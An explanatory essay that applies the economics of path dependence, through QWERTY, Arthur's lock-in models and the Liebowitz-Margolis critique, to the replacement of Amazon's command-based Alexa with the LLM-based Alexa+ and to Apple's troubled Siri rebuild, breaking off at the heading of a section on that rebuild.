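# Path dependence of product decisions made while AI systems were still weak

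## What path dependence means for a product

Path dependence means that an earlier choice makes some later options easier and others harder, so the order of events affects the result. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why keyboard layouts and railway gauges persisted after the conditions that produced them had gone. It also applies to products that use artificial intelligence (AI). When AI systems could still do little, companies decided what many of these products would look like, what they could read or change on a user's computer, and what data they would keep. The systems improved greatly within a few years. Some of the early choices remained in place, and companies reversed others with widely varying difficulty.

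The way people phrase requests to a chatbot is a small example of path dependence. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 chat sessions by 7,955 people who used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models between April 2023 and May 2024. Although a chatbot accepts any wording, users settled on a few phrasings within a handful of sessions, and the wording they had tried early came back 5 to 50 times more often later. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again. The logs cannot establish what caused either pattern.

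Lock-in is strong path dependence, where the people deciding won't accept the losses that come with leaving the earlier choice. A switching cost is the money, time, data or habits that a user, developer or company loses by moving to another design. A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing, so it can last for years without anyone preferring it.

The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, matched a spoken sentence to one entry on a fixed list of requests, which engineers call intents, such as setting a timer, playing a song or reporting the weather. If nothing matched, the assistant returned an error or a web search. A large language model (LLM) has no such list. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and it can respond to requests that no engineer planned for. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November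 2022, put an LLM behind a plain text box. Companies then built agents on the same kind of model. A simple chatbot only answers in text, but an agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by searching a folder, editing a file and running a program. Each of these advances let products do more while people were still using the commands, screens and settings of the previous one.

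### QWERTY and increasing returns

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars clashed and jammed when a typist pressed keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the alphabetical keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. Mechanics at the arms maker E. Remington and Sons nearly finished the layout in 1873.

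The engineering reason for QWERTY soon disappeared. Rival machines of the 1880s avoided the jamming problem, some by doing without typebars, and a few had an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. QWERTY had hardly any lead at the start of that decade, when the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on it.

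David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Three conditions then worked together. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, each new QWERTY typist gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each purchase gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which created economies of scale across the whole system. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, so the investment in skill was close to irreversible. Manufacturers could change keyboards at falling cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Software companies are often in the manufacturers' position, because they can rewrite their product more easily than customers can relearn it or rebuild what they have connected to it.

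The economist W. Brian Arthur supplied the general theory in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes it more valuable to the next adopter. Arthur showed that when returns are increasing, chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily displace it.

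Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* illustrates the mechanism with two technologies, A and B, that compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the adopters prefer A, which is initially worth 10 to them, while B is worth 8. For the other half, the values are reversed. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1 for everyone who comes later. At first, each person chooses the technology they prefer. But once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, it is worth more even to those who prefer B, and from then on nobody chooses B. Which technology gets that lead depends on who happened to arrive early.

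In a second version, all adopters have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten people who adopt it. B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten who adopt it. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

The first version of Arthur's paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes the situation of most AI products better than a race between two equal newcomers does. Arthur says the most common real case involves no accident. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to the technology, and better alternatives cannot get started. One of his examples is FORTRAN, a programming language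 from the 1950s. Similarly, an assistant that recognises a short list of commands was a sound design for a system that could not understand much else.

### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies when a company weighs an old design against a new one. Suppose the old design is worth 4 to a user on its own merits, plus 0.1 for each other user, developer or program that depends on it. The new design is worth 9 and has no dependents yet. The two are equal when the old design has 50 dependents, and beyond that the old design is worth more. With 100 dependents, it is worth 14 to the new design's 9, even though the new design is more than twice as good on its own merits.

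| Dependents of the old design | Value of the old design | Against a new design worth 9 | Against a new design worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | New wins | New wins |
| 50 | 9 | Tie | New wins |
| 100 | 14 | Old wins | New wins |
| 150 | 19 | Old wins | Old wins |

Growth in AI capability makes a redesign more valuable, which can expose a lock-in and, if the growth continues, break it. Suppose the old design is worth 4 and a redesign around an early, weak model would have been worth 3. The old design was then the better product, and nobody had a reason to speak of lock-in. Once better models raise the redesign's value to 9, the old design stays in place only because of its hundred dependents, and the lock-in becomes visible. If models improve again and the redesign reaches 15, users leave even though every dependent is still in place.

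Because the company owns both designs, it can also withdraw the old one on an announced date, which the typewriter makers could not do. No user gains by moving first, because that means giving up 14 for 9. But if all hundred dependents moved at once, and each added 0.1 to the new design as it had to the old, the new design would be worth 9 + 10 = 19, against 14 for the old one. Users gain overall if the burden of moving is less than 5 for each of them. The risk for the company is that people who have to move anyway will also look at competitors' products, and will no longer have the hundred dependents as a reason to stay.

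In practice, one hospital or bank that has built its procedures around a product may matter more than thousands of casual users.

### Easy to change early, easy to judge late

In the example, changing the design costs least when *n* is small, which is also when a company knows least about what the new design will be worth. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can still steer it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

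Collingridge wrote about society's control over technology, which is a larger matter than a company's control over its own product. He did not consider the dilemma hopeless, and Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite it but neglect his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to choose designs whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and to manage entrenchment, in which more and more things come to rely on a technology. He also favoured systems of many small units over a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. A software team follows similar advice when it keeps the AI model separate from the rest of the product so that it can replace either one.

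The worked example suggests a qualification to Collingridge's account, in which late changes are difficult because more things come to depend on the original decision while the benefit of changing it stays about the same. In AI that benefit has been rising, so a late change can take more work than an early one and still be more worthwhile.

### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis agree that the past shapes the present. They doubt that it often leaves markets stuck with mistakes that someone could have avoided, and they accuse other economists of proving the first point and then claiming the second. To keep the claims apart, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

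- **First degree.** An early choice binds later ones and does no harm. A person who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life, and nothing is lost.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People may regret the result and find it costly to change. It was still a reasonable decision on the information they had.
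- **Third degree.** A better option was within reach, or still is, and people who knew enough to take it did not.

Only the third degree amounts to a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider it rare. They argue from Arthur's second set of payoffs, where everybody picks A although B would have had a higher payoff in the end. If adopters know how the payoffs develop, they can see that B will prevail and choose it from the start. If nobody knows, the mistake is second-degree. A third-degree error requires someone who knows that B is better and fails to profit from the knowledge. An owner of B, for example, could profit by selling it below cost to the first adopters and recovering the loss from later ones.

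Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders as their main historical evidence. They point out that Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, although in the popular story it was VHS that used an early lead to beat a superior rival. Sony had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, which held one hour of tape, while the larger VHS cassette held two. In the summer of 1977 the American manufacturer RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers wanted to tape whole films and football games, and Sony's head start did not make up for Betamax's shorter recording time.

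The claim that QWERTY is much worse for typists than rival layouts looks weak, but the claim that early events helped to select it has held up rather better. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which indicated that switching to the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert recounts that they showed the experiments behind the large claims were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. He adds that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won in the first place, through typing instruction that other people offered for that layout. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested parts of the story with probability theory and electronic searches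 and sided with David and Arthur.

The point about ownership is strong in AI, where a few companies own the products and can subsidise a better design. Some technology companies have also pursued increasing returns on purpose. Eric Schmidt, once chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said of the company's programming language, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas", according to *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist. The objection's point about foresight is weaker. Puffert replies that the cases which interest path-dependence theorists typically involve people who could not see ahead, and that this is normal in new markets. For that reason, most product decisions from the years of weak AI are probably of the second degree. A decision moves to the third degree if a better design becomes known and is worth more than the cost of moving to it, but the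 company still does not move.

### What holds an old design in place

Dependent code is the most visible source of persistence. Outside developers write programs that rely on a product behaving in a certain way, such as the skills (separate voice applications) that run inside Alexa, and those programs may stop working when the product changes. User habits are harder to see, and no company can rewrite them. They may also spread from person to person. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) extends Arthur's lock-in to people's reliance on AI and argues that individually sensible choices to delegate work can add up to lower shared standards of checking. This result comes from a theoretical model, and field evidence would have to confirm it.

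Accumulated data makes change harder for both users and companies. A user who leaves may lose years of saved conversations or learned preferences, and a company that deletes recordings gives up material it could use to improve its systems. Contracts restrict design changes more directly, since a business customer may have paid for a feature through a fixed date.

The remaining sources of path dependence are inside the company. A team whose target is a single number, as watch time once was at YouTube, tends to reject designs that lower it, whatever their other merits. Team structure has a similar effect, because a product with its own department has managers and a budget that depend on its survival. Sydow (2009) describes how such self-reinforcing mechanisms can lead to organisational lock-in over three stages. Executives can change a target or merge two departments by their own decision,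 but they cannot do the same with code and habits that belong to other people.

### Would the company choose it again?

A design may survive because it still brings in revenue or suits most users, in which case a company with no history would pick it too. Survival alone is therefore not evidence of path dependence. The test is whether the company would choose the same design if it started today. If it would, present incentives are enough to explain the outcome. If it would choose differently but keeps the design anyway, the earlier choice accounts for at least part of the result.

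The question has to be about starting again rather than switching, as an old exchange about typists shows. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard, if a better one existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this circular because it assumes that markets would already have corrected any failure. The company's refusal to switch also can't show whether QWERTY is the best layout, because a firm with 3,000 QWERTY typists would refuse both if QWERTY were the best and if it were poor but switching costs were high.

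The imagined fresh start must keep today's technology and costs but leave out the habits, code and data that the earlier choice created anywhere in the market, including among competitors' customers. Otherwise QWERTY, the most famous example of path dependence, would not count as one. A new keyboard maker today would certainly choose QWERTY, because nearly all its customers already know it.

Nobody can run such an experiment, but some real situations come close. If a newcomer with no customers to protect builds the product differently, or the old company does so when it enters a new line of business, that is evidence of path dependence. If newcomers keep arriving at the same design for reasons unrelated to what users already know, the design probably still works well. And if a company drops an old feature and its users grumble for a week but stay, switching was easy for them.

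Often both explanations will be partly true, because an early choice can create the incentive that later sustains it. A company that picked one measure of success and then built its advertising business around it earns more by keeping that measure. For David, showing that history mattered in such a case requires evidence that several workable and lasting options were open at the time of the original decision, and that whoever chose among them gave little weight to the consequences that matter now.

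## Alexa: replacing an assistant built from commands and skills

Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 as the voice assistant in the Echo, a speaker that picks up speech from across a room. It began with about 13 functions, all built by Amazon, and grew by adding more functions of the same kind. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a replacement built around LLMs. By then, hundreds of millions of devices ran the old assistant, and many households used it every day to control their lights and play music.

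### One request through the original Alexa

Suppose someone in a kitchen says, "Alexa, set a pasta timer for ten minutes." The original Alexa handled the sentence in five steps:

1. The Echo detected the wake word, "Alexa", and sent the sound that followed to Amazon's servers. (Three Echo models could process speech at home for American customers until March 2025, when, as DatacenterDynamics reported, Amazon withdrew the option.)
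2. Speech recognition software turned the sound into text.
3. Another program compared the text with the list of intents and picked the likeliest one, in this case setting a timer.
4. The timer intent had blanks to fill, which Amazon calls slots. "Ten minutes" went into the slot for the duration and "pasta" into the slot for the name. If the user had left out the duration, Alexa would have asked for it.
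5. Ordinary code started the timer, and Alexa read out a confirmation that someone had written in advance.

Outside developers built their skills on the same plan. For a hypothetical skill called Tide Times, the developer defines an intent for high tide, with slots for a place and a day, and types in sentences people are likely to use, such as "when is high tide in Dover". When a user says, "Alexa, ask Tide Times when high tide is in Dover tomorrow," Amazon's software recognises the skill's name, fills the two slots and passes them to the developer's program, which looks up the answer. A user who asks whether the beach will be under water after lunch gets no answer, because the developer did not anticipate that sentence. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, compares these early skills to the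 command-line interfaces of the 1970s. Amazon later let users leave out the skill's name in some cases and allowed exchanges of several turns, but the software still matched patterns.

The design needed little from the language technology of 2014, because the software only had to distinguish a limited set of requests, each of which engineers could test. Alexa was a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules, according to the Fortune investigation *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024). It took the same action every time it recognised a given command, and changed nothing in the house when it could not match a sentence.

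### What came to depend on it

Amazon had sold more than 20 million Alexa devices by 2017 and more than half a billion by 2024. Many of them control other equipment. In an Amazon conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, mentioned over a billion connected devices. Owners had also set up routines, in which a phrase or a time of day sets off several actions, so that "good night" might turn off the lamps, lock the door and lower the heating. A routine is useful only if nobody has to check it afterwards, so an assistant that converses very well but leaves the door unlocked one night in twenty is a poor replacement for one that always locks it.

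Users had also adapted to Alexa by phrasing requests the way it required, much as people once typed keywords into a search engine. Rupanagudi called this "Alexa speak". The habit resembles typists' investment in QWERTY, but it was easier to carry over because an LLM can accept "turn on the kitchen light" as well as looser phrasings. Users did, however, risk losing speed and certainty.

Outside developers had made more than 160,000 skills by April 2024, according to an Amazon spokesperson cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon to Change How Alexa Developers Are Paid*. Users probably relied on skills less than that number suggests. Amazon was then closing a scheme, begun in 2017, that paid developers, and the spokesperson said fewer than 1 percent of developers still used it.

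Amazon organised the Alexa division, like the product, into large domains such as Home, Music, Entertainment and Shopping. The division had 10,000 employees before the layoffs that preceded Goldman's article, and each domain had hundreds of staff, several directors and a vice president. This structure was workable while requests for a song and for a lamp ran through separate code.

Revenue does little to explain why Alexa's old design stayed in place. Goldman describes Alexa as a cost centre that reportedly lost billions of dollars a year, and says Amazon valued it mainly for keeping customers close to its shops and for the data it gathered. The things that depended on the old design must therefore explain more of why it lasted.

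### Separate skills and separate teams

Mihail Eric was a research scientist at Alexa AI from early 2019 to July 2021. His *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* (Eric, 2024) describes the skill system as an attempt to apply Amazon's preference for decentralisation to conversation. Separate teams owned the skills, and each skill behaved like an independent bot. But someone who books a table through one skill and then asks another for a taxi expects the taxi skill to know the restaurant and the time. Eric writes that Alexa's internal design made it infeasible to pass such context between skills.

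Eric's team, which grew from two people to about twenty, built early LLMs for Alexa, but most of its technology never reached customers. He blames much of this on incentives. His team once found that a faulty labelling scheme had led annotators to mislabel thousands of user requests a day for months. Changing the scheme would have taken several months of approvals and would not have helped the manager responsible get promoted, so Eric's team gave up. A plan to train large models with a group in Amazon's cloud business also failed, and each side built its own system.

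Eric now considers the skill system premature for the conversational technology of its time. That is a second-degree error in Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, since nobody in 2015 could have built the alternative. His years at Amazon are harder to classify, because by then people inside the company were working on the technology that later replaced the old design, and the organisation made little use of it. But Goldman reports that Amazon's early language models were much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3 and far from ready for a product, so it is doubtful that Amazon could have built a better Alexa in 2020. Eric's account is also one person's recollection, published three years after he left.

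### The version that never shipped

In September 2023 David Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, demonstrated an LLM-based Alexa that users could start by saying "Alexa, let's chat". Amazon said American customers would soon get a free preview. Nine months later it had tested the feature only on small groups. Goldman asked more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa what had gone wrong, and all of them spoke anonymously.

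They said that the data was less useful than outsiders assumed. Alexa had years of recorded requests, but these were commands such as "turn on the lights", and a model learns to converse from examples of conversation. One former scientist said that customers were "talking in Alexa language". The teams had to generate artificial dialogues instead, without knowing how people would talk to an assistant that did not yet exist. Amazon had half a billion devices in people's homes, but the old interface had limited how useful their recordings were for building a new one.

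In the old Alexa, teams could improve their own domains without consulting each other, but now they all shared the central LLM. Each team wanted to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that team's tasks. After the Home team improved the model's handling of lamps and thermostats, the Music team trained it on music examples, and the model became worse at Home tasks. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, affects deep learning models in general. A scientist from the Home team said that finding a setting to suit twelve domains was "almost a lottery".

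People at Amazon also disagreed about whether to keep the old system running. The demonstration had shown conversation, but people mostly used Alexa to carry out commands. One former manager became convinced that Amazon would need two complete technology stacks for a while, one for the old functions and one for the new. His superiors did not want to hear it. When Amazon laid him off in November 2023, he said, the message was still to "burn the bridge" with the old model.

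Amazon disputed much of this. A spokesperson called the former researchers' details "dated", although many of the researchers had left within the previous six months. She said the company had access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, though former staff had complained of having too few modern ones. She also denied that Alexa ranked below the company's business assistant, and that privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested. She gave no evidence at the time of how Alexa used Claude. Eight months later Amazon named Claude as one of the models in Alexa+, so either the account of a ban was wrong or Amazon had dropped the ban.

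Some of the reported causes have nothing to do with Alexa's history. One former scientist said the team had trained its LLM on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), against 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. A start-up with the same data and chips would have struggled too. But the command-style recordings, the rival domains and the need to keep existing functions working did come from the earlier design. Goldman's sources said that competitors such as OpenAI had no old stack to navigate and no existing features to defend.

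### University teams with the same problem

Outsiders can rarely study Amazon's engineers directly, so for *Innovating Alexa amid the Rise of Large Language Models*, the sociologist Niklas Strüver studied people who had competed for the Alexa Prize. Amazon has held these contests since 2017. University teams build bots, which American Alexa users try and rate from one to five stars. In the best-known contest, teams try to build a bot that can hold a coherent conversation for 20 minutes. In others, the bot guides a user through a recipe or lets the user steer a robot in a video game.

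Strüver wrote to 158 people who had competed in 2022 and 2023, and in early 2024 he interviewed twelve of them for an hour each. The twelve were seven doctoral students, two master's students and three professors, from ten teams. ChatGPT came out while they were competing, and one recalled that users suddenly expected much better conversation than the rule-based systems could provide.

The competitors valued LLMs above all for flexibility. An LLM can talk about sports that the writers of a scripted dialogue didn't think of, and it can respond when a user asks its opinion of Taylor Swift, which the scripts didn't cover. But LLMs responded slowly. One developer, whom Strüver calls Scott, said that users who had to wait around ten seconds got bored, left and gave a bad rating, and that a quick, mediocre answer was better than a slow, good one. Eight of the twelve complained of limited computing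 resources as well as delays, so some of the slowness may have come from their budgets.

Reliability was the other worry. A script gives the answer its author wrote, while an LLM can contradict itself or make things up. A competitor whom Strüver calls Breen thought ChatGPT seemed impressive partly because little depended on its being right, and asked, "what are the situations where being wrong 10% of the time is okay?" That error rate would not be acceptable for a task such as locking a door.

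One team had entered the contest for several years and had a stock of hand-written dialogues. A member, under the pseudonym Dart, said that the dialogues were good and the team did not want to discard them, but that they limited what it could do. The team worked LLM-generated phrases into the old scripts and had to invent rules for when the bot should leave a script and when it should return. Dart thought that some rivals had designed their whole architecture from scratch. This comes close to the fresh start that the test for path dependence calls for, because those rivals entered the same contest in the same year with the same tools, but without earlier work to build on. The inherited scripts made one kind of bot easy to build and another kind hard, but they were good scripts and not simply a mistake that the team was stuck with.

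Scott's team moved further from its original design. Its bot began as mostly hand-written rules, and the team removed them in large pieces, showing the old version to some users and the new one to others. The new version often did worse, so the developers read the badly rated conversations to find out why. A team can also become dependent on an early choice within a single season. Breen said of their own team, "We got something working fast and then never replaced it."

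Twelve volunteers out of 158 are a small sample, and the contest bots ran separately from the regular Alexa. Strüver assumes that Amazon's own engineers faced similar decisions in the year after ChatGPT's release, which is plausible given what Goldman's sources said. A competitor called Longwei doubted that Amazon could easily change Alexa's established course and commit fully to LLMs.

### How Alexa+ works

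An LLM only produces text, so to turn on a lamp it has to write a correct instruction for the lamp's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that one program accepts from another. Amazon said at the launch of Alexa+ that it had built a new architecture to connect LLMs with the APIs of tens of thousands of services and devices. Alexa+ can use several APIs in a row, for instance to book a restaurant and then text the details to a friend. If a company has no suitable API, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would. The system sends each request to the model that suits it best, from a set that includes Claude and Amazon's Nova models.

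At the conference, Rupanagudi gave the example of asking Alexa+ to let him know whenever his dog had not been fed by noon. His colleague Luu Tran, an engineer on the project, explained that an LLM first has to choose the right "expert", Amazon's name for a group of tools such as reminders, calendars or notifications. It then selects one of that expert's APIs, works out which details the API needs and supplies them: the time, the condition, how often to check and what message to send. The later steps can hardly correct a wrong choice of expert.

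If an assistant makes four such choices to complete a request, and each is right 98 percent of the time independently of the others, the request succeeds 0.98⁴ ≈ 92 percent of the time. A household that gives twenty commands a day would see one or two failures a day. At 99.9 percent for each choice, it would see one about every twelve days. The old Alexa, with its few fixed commands, had accustomed people to reliability much closer to the second case.

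Tran's team ran into the conflict between domains again, in another form. When the LLM chose badly, the engineers added examples to its prompt, the text sent to the model with every request. After a while, adding more examples made the results worse. Including a list of the lamps in a house helped with lighting requests but hurt music requests. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon. The engineers then removed many of the examples, gave the APIs clearer structures and supplied only the context each request needed.

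Once the system was accurate enough, it was still too slow, because people will wait for a chatbot to type but expect a lamp to come on at once. An LLM takes far longer to write tokens than to read them, so the engineers did not let the finished product write out its reasoning before it acted. They also merged small APIs into larger ones so that a request needed fewer calls to the model, and stored the results of processing the parts of the prompt that never change. In some cases, a small, fast model and a larger, more accurate one both work on a request. Alexa+ starts to act on the small model's result and drops it if the larger model's result differs. This is safe only for actions that are harmless or that the system can undo.

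This tuning made Alexa+ more dependable but also more robotic, and the team had to relax it to restore some personality. Alexa+ still uses simpler software where that is enough. Nobody needs an LLM to understand "Alexa, stop", Tran said, and a conventional model answers questions about documents that users have sent in. A new company would probably make the same choice, because these older methods work well for these tasks.

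### Which skills came along

Amazon did not treat all the developers who depended on Alexa the same way. For common categories such as music and smart-home devices, it rebuilt the system's internals and left the developers' side unchanged, according to *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025). Spotify's product director said in the same announcement that the company had not had to deal with the overhaul. Amazon thus did the work itself in categories where breaking the connection would have silenced speakers and left lamps unresponsive in millions of homes.

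Makers of other skills had more to do. They could fill in a form asking Amazon to consider their skill for Alexa+, or rebuild it with new developer kits, which were at first open only to selected companies. Amazon told the technology newsletter Lowpass that Alexa+ would support "the vast majority of original Alexa skills that customers use" from the start. That promise may therefore have left out most of the 160,000 skills, since a small share of them could account for nearly all use. Lowpass expected many lesser-known skills to disappear. Aiir, whose software runs radio stations' skills, told stations on its help page *Skills on Alexa+* that there appeared to be no backward compatibility once a device had moved to Alexa+. A listener who wanted the station back had to return to the original Alexa.

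Smart-home owners could also lose Alexa control of their devices, despite the protected categories. In the forum thread *ISY skill will soon no longer work at all on Alexa+*, the owner of a home-automation controller reported that Alexa+ carried out each command and then warned that the device would stop working with Alexa on 4 November because its skill had not been upgraded. The owner could either wait for the maker to upgrade it or go back to the old assistant.

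In July 2026 Amazon made it easier for developers to move to Alexa+. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) introduced a kit for devices whose functions had not fitted the old smart-home categories, such as a washing machine with 30 cycles. Amazon also adopted the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, so a company that has already built such a connection for another assistant can bring it to Alexa+. This makes it easier for companies to join Alexa, but also to serve its competitors.

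### The automatic upgrade

Early in 2026 Amazon began moving members of Prime, its paid subscription programme, to Alexa+ without asking them first. Bonifield reported in *Amazon has started automatically upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* that members could not opt out of the upgrade but could switch back to the old Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". A spokesperson said in *Amazon Alexa+ Is Now Available to Everyone* (2026) that Amazon had notified customers and told them how to switch back.

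The upgrade made Alexa+ the default, so households that did nothing moved from the old assistant to the new one. People who barely noticed a difference, or who disliked it but never learned the command to switch back, stayed on Alexa+. The command made the upgrade less risky for Amazon, because a customer whose routines broke could return to the old Alexa instead of buying another company's speaker.

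Some users did return to the old Alexa. Martin Thalberg, a German reviewer with several Echo devices, switched Alexa+ off after a week (mobiFlip, *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, 2026). The old Alexa's limited understanding had often annoyed him, but he used it for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio, and he only needed it to do those reliably. He thinks Amazon spoiled the part that worked well. He suspects that many people bought Alexa as a remote control for the home and gain little from being able to converse with it.

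Amazon's own figures are much more favourable. In July 2026 it reported that customers talked to Alexa+ two to three times as much as before, set up twice as many routines and used their smart-home devices nearly 50 percent more in the first month after upgrading. It did not say how many customers went back to the old Alexa. The increase in routines is the strongest evidence, since people seldom automate more of their home through something they distrust. The increase in conversation is weaker evidence, because users also talk more when they have to repeat commands.

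### Alexa in late 2026

On 28 October 2026, Amazon (2026) said in *Amazon unveils its newest lineup of Alexa devices* that "the new Alexa experiences" had hundreds of millions of users, a phrase that may cover more than Alexa+ on a speaker. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that a more exact figure that circulated the same week, over 400 million users in a year, is for Amazon's shopping assistant.

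Most people who use Alexa+ pay nothing extra for it. It is free for all Prime members (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*) and, since August 2026, for everyone in the United States with a Fire TV, Amazon's television device (Rao, 2026, *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*). Amazon also advertises that anyone can try it free in a web browser (*Alexa+ at your fingertips*). At the start of the year, Amazon set the price for other customers at $20 a month. In Japan, where Alexa+ arrived in October, people without Prime will pay 3,000 yen a month once early access ends (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026).

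Amazon has meanwhile removed parts of the old developer system one at a time. Amazon's *Deprecated Features*, which the company last updated on 17 August 2026, includes these withdrawals:

| Feature for developers | Withdrawn | Replacement that Amazon names |
|---|---|---|
| Developer Rewards payments | 1 July 2024 | None |
| Access to users' shopping and to-do lists | 1 July 2024 | Custom skills |
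| A/B testing of skills | 21 August 2025 | None |
| Smart Home API, version 2 | 1 November 2025 | Version 3 |
| Skill quality score | 28 April 2026 | None |
| Routines Kit | 13 May 2026 | Custom tasks and triggers |
| Automotive skills | 7 August 2026 | None |

Alexa+ did not cause all of these changes. Amazon closed its interfaces for baby-care records in 2020 and for school information in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Routines Kit was a tool for developers, and users still have their routines. Custom skills, the core of the old system, remain available, and Amazon directs developers to them as the substitute for several withdrawn features. But individual companies are withdrawing their skills. Plex, a media-streaming company, switched off its Alexa skill on 15 June 2026.

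The original Alexa still runs. In February 2025 Amazon promised to keep supporting it and set no end date, and Echo devices that cannot run Alexa+ still use it. Thalberg could still switch off Alexa+ in November 2026. Amazon therefore runs two assistants, much as the former manager had predicted in 2023, when his superiors wanted to abandon the old system. Maintaining both takes money and engineers' time, but it lets households keep their old routines and skills for now.

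## Siri and Google Assistant: two other ways to replace an old assistant

Like Amazon, Apple and Google wanted to replace an assistant that people already relied on with one built on LLMs. Siri came to the iPhone in 2011, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. Both handled a limited range of spoken commands, and people used them for alarms, calls, directions and lights. Apple tried to add new abilities to the existing Siri, gave up on that version and rebuilt the assistant before releasing it. Google built a second assistant, Gemini, released it while it still lacked many of the old one's functions, and offered both on phones for two and a half years.

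### What Apple promised in June 2024

Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence at its developer conference, WWDC, in June 2024. A year later, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, explained what had happened to them in an interview for Ulanoff's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025). Apple had shipped some of the promised changes to Siri, which now followed conversations better, handled slips of the tongue and accepted typed requests.

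Two abilities were still missing. One was searching the user's own data, so that someone could ask for the podcast a colleague had sent without remembering whether it came by message or email. The other was acting inside many more apps through "app intents", which are actions that a developer makes available to the rest of the system.

Federighi said Apple had worked on two architectures for these abilities. Version one was running shortly before the conference, and Apple used it for the videos it showed there. Apple expected to release it by December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Version two was a "deeper end-to-end architecture" that Apple already knew it wanted in the long run. Engineers spent months improving version one, but Apple still didn't think its quality would be acceptable to customers. In March 2025 Apple announced a delay and turned to version two.

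### Old code for alarms, new code for personal requests

In May 2025, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett gave a more detailed and less flattering account, which Tsai (2025) excerpts at length in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*. Unnamed people inside Apple told them that the company had split Siri in half. The old code still ran established functions such as alarms, and new code handled requests that drew on personal data. Apple considered the split necessary to get the new features out quickly. Individual features looked good, but they began to fail when engineers merged the code and tested everything together.

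Suppose a user says, "Wake me two hours before the flight in my sister's email." The new code has to find the email and the departure time, and the old code has to set the alarm. Another part of the system must first work out that the request needs both, then pass the time to the old code in a form it accepts. If the user adds, "Actually, make it three hours," the old code has to change an alarm but has no record of the flight. The combined system can fail even when the old and new code each pass their own tests.

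Bloomberg also reported that Apple was aiming for April 2025, and that Federighi tried a test version on his own phone a few weeks earlier. He was shocked that many advertised features did not work, including a voice search for a driver's licence number. Apple has not confirmed that story. But Federighi's own description supports the report of a split. He called version one "sort of half of the V2 architecture" and said version two extended the new design across all of Siri.

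### The rebuild

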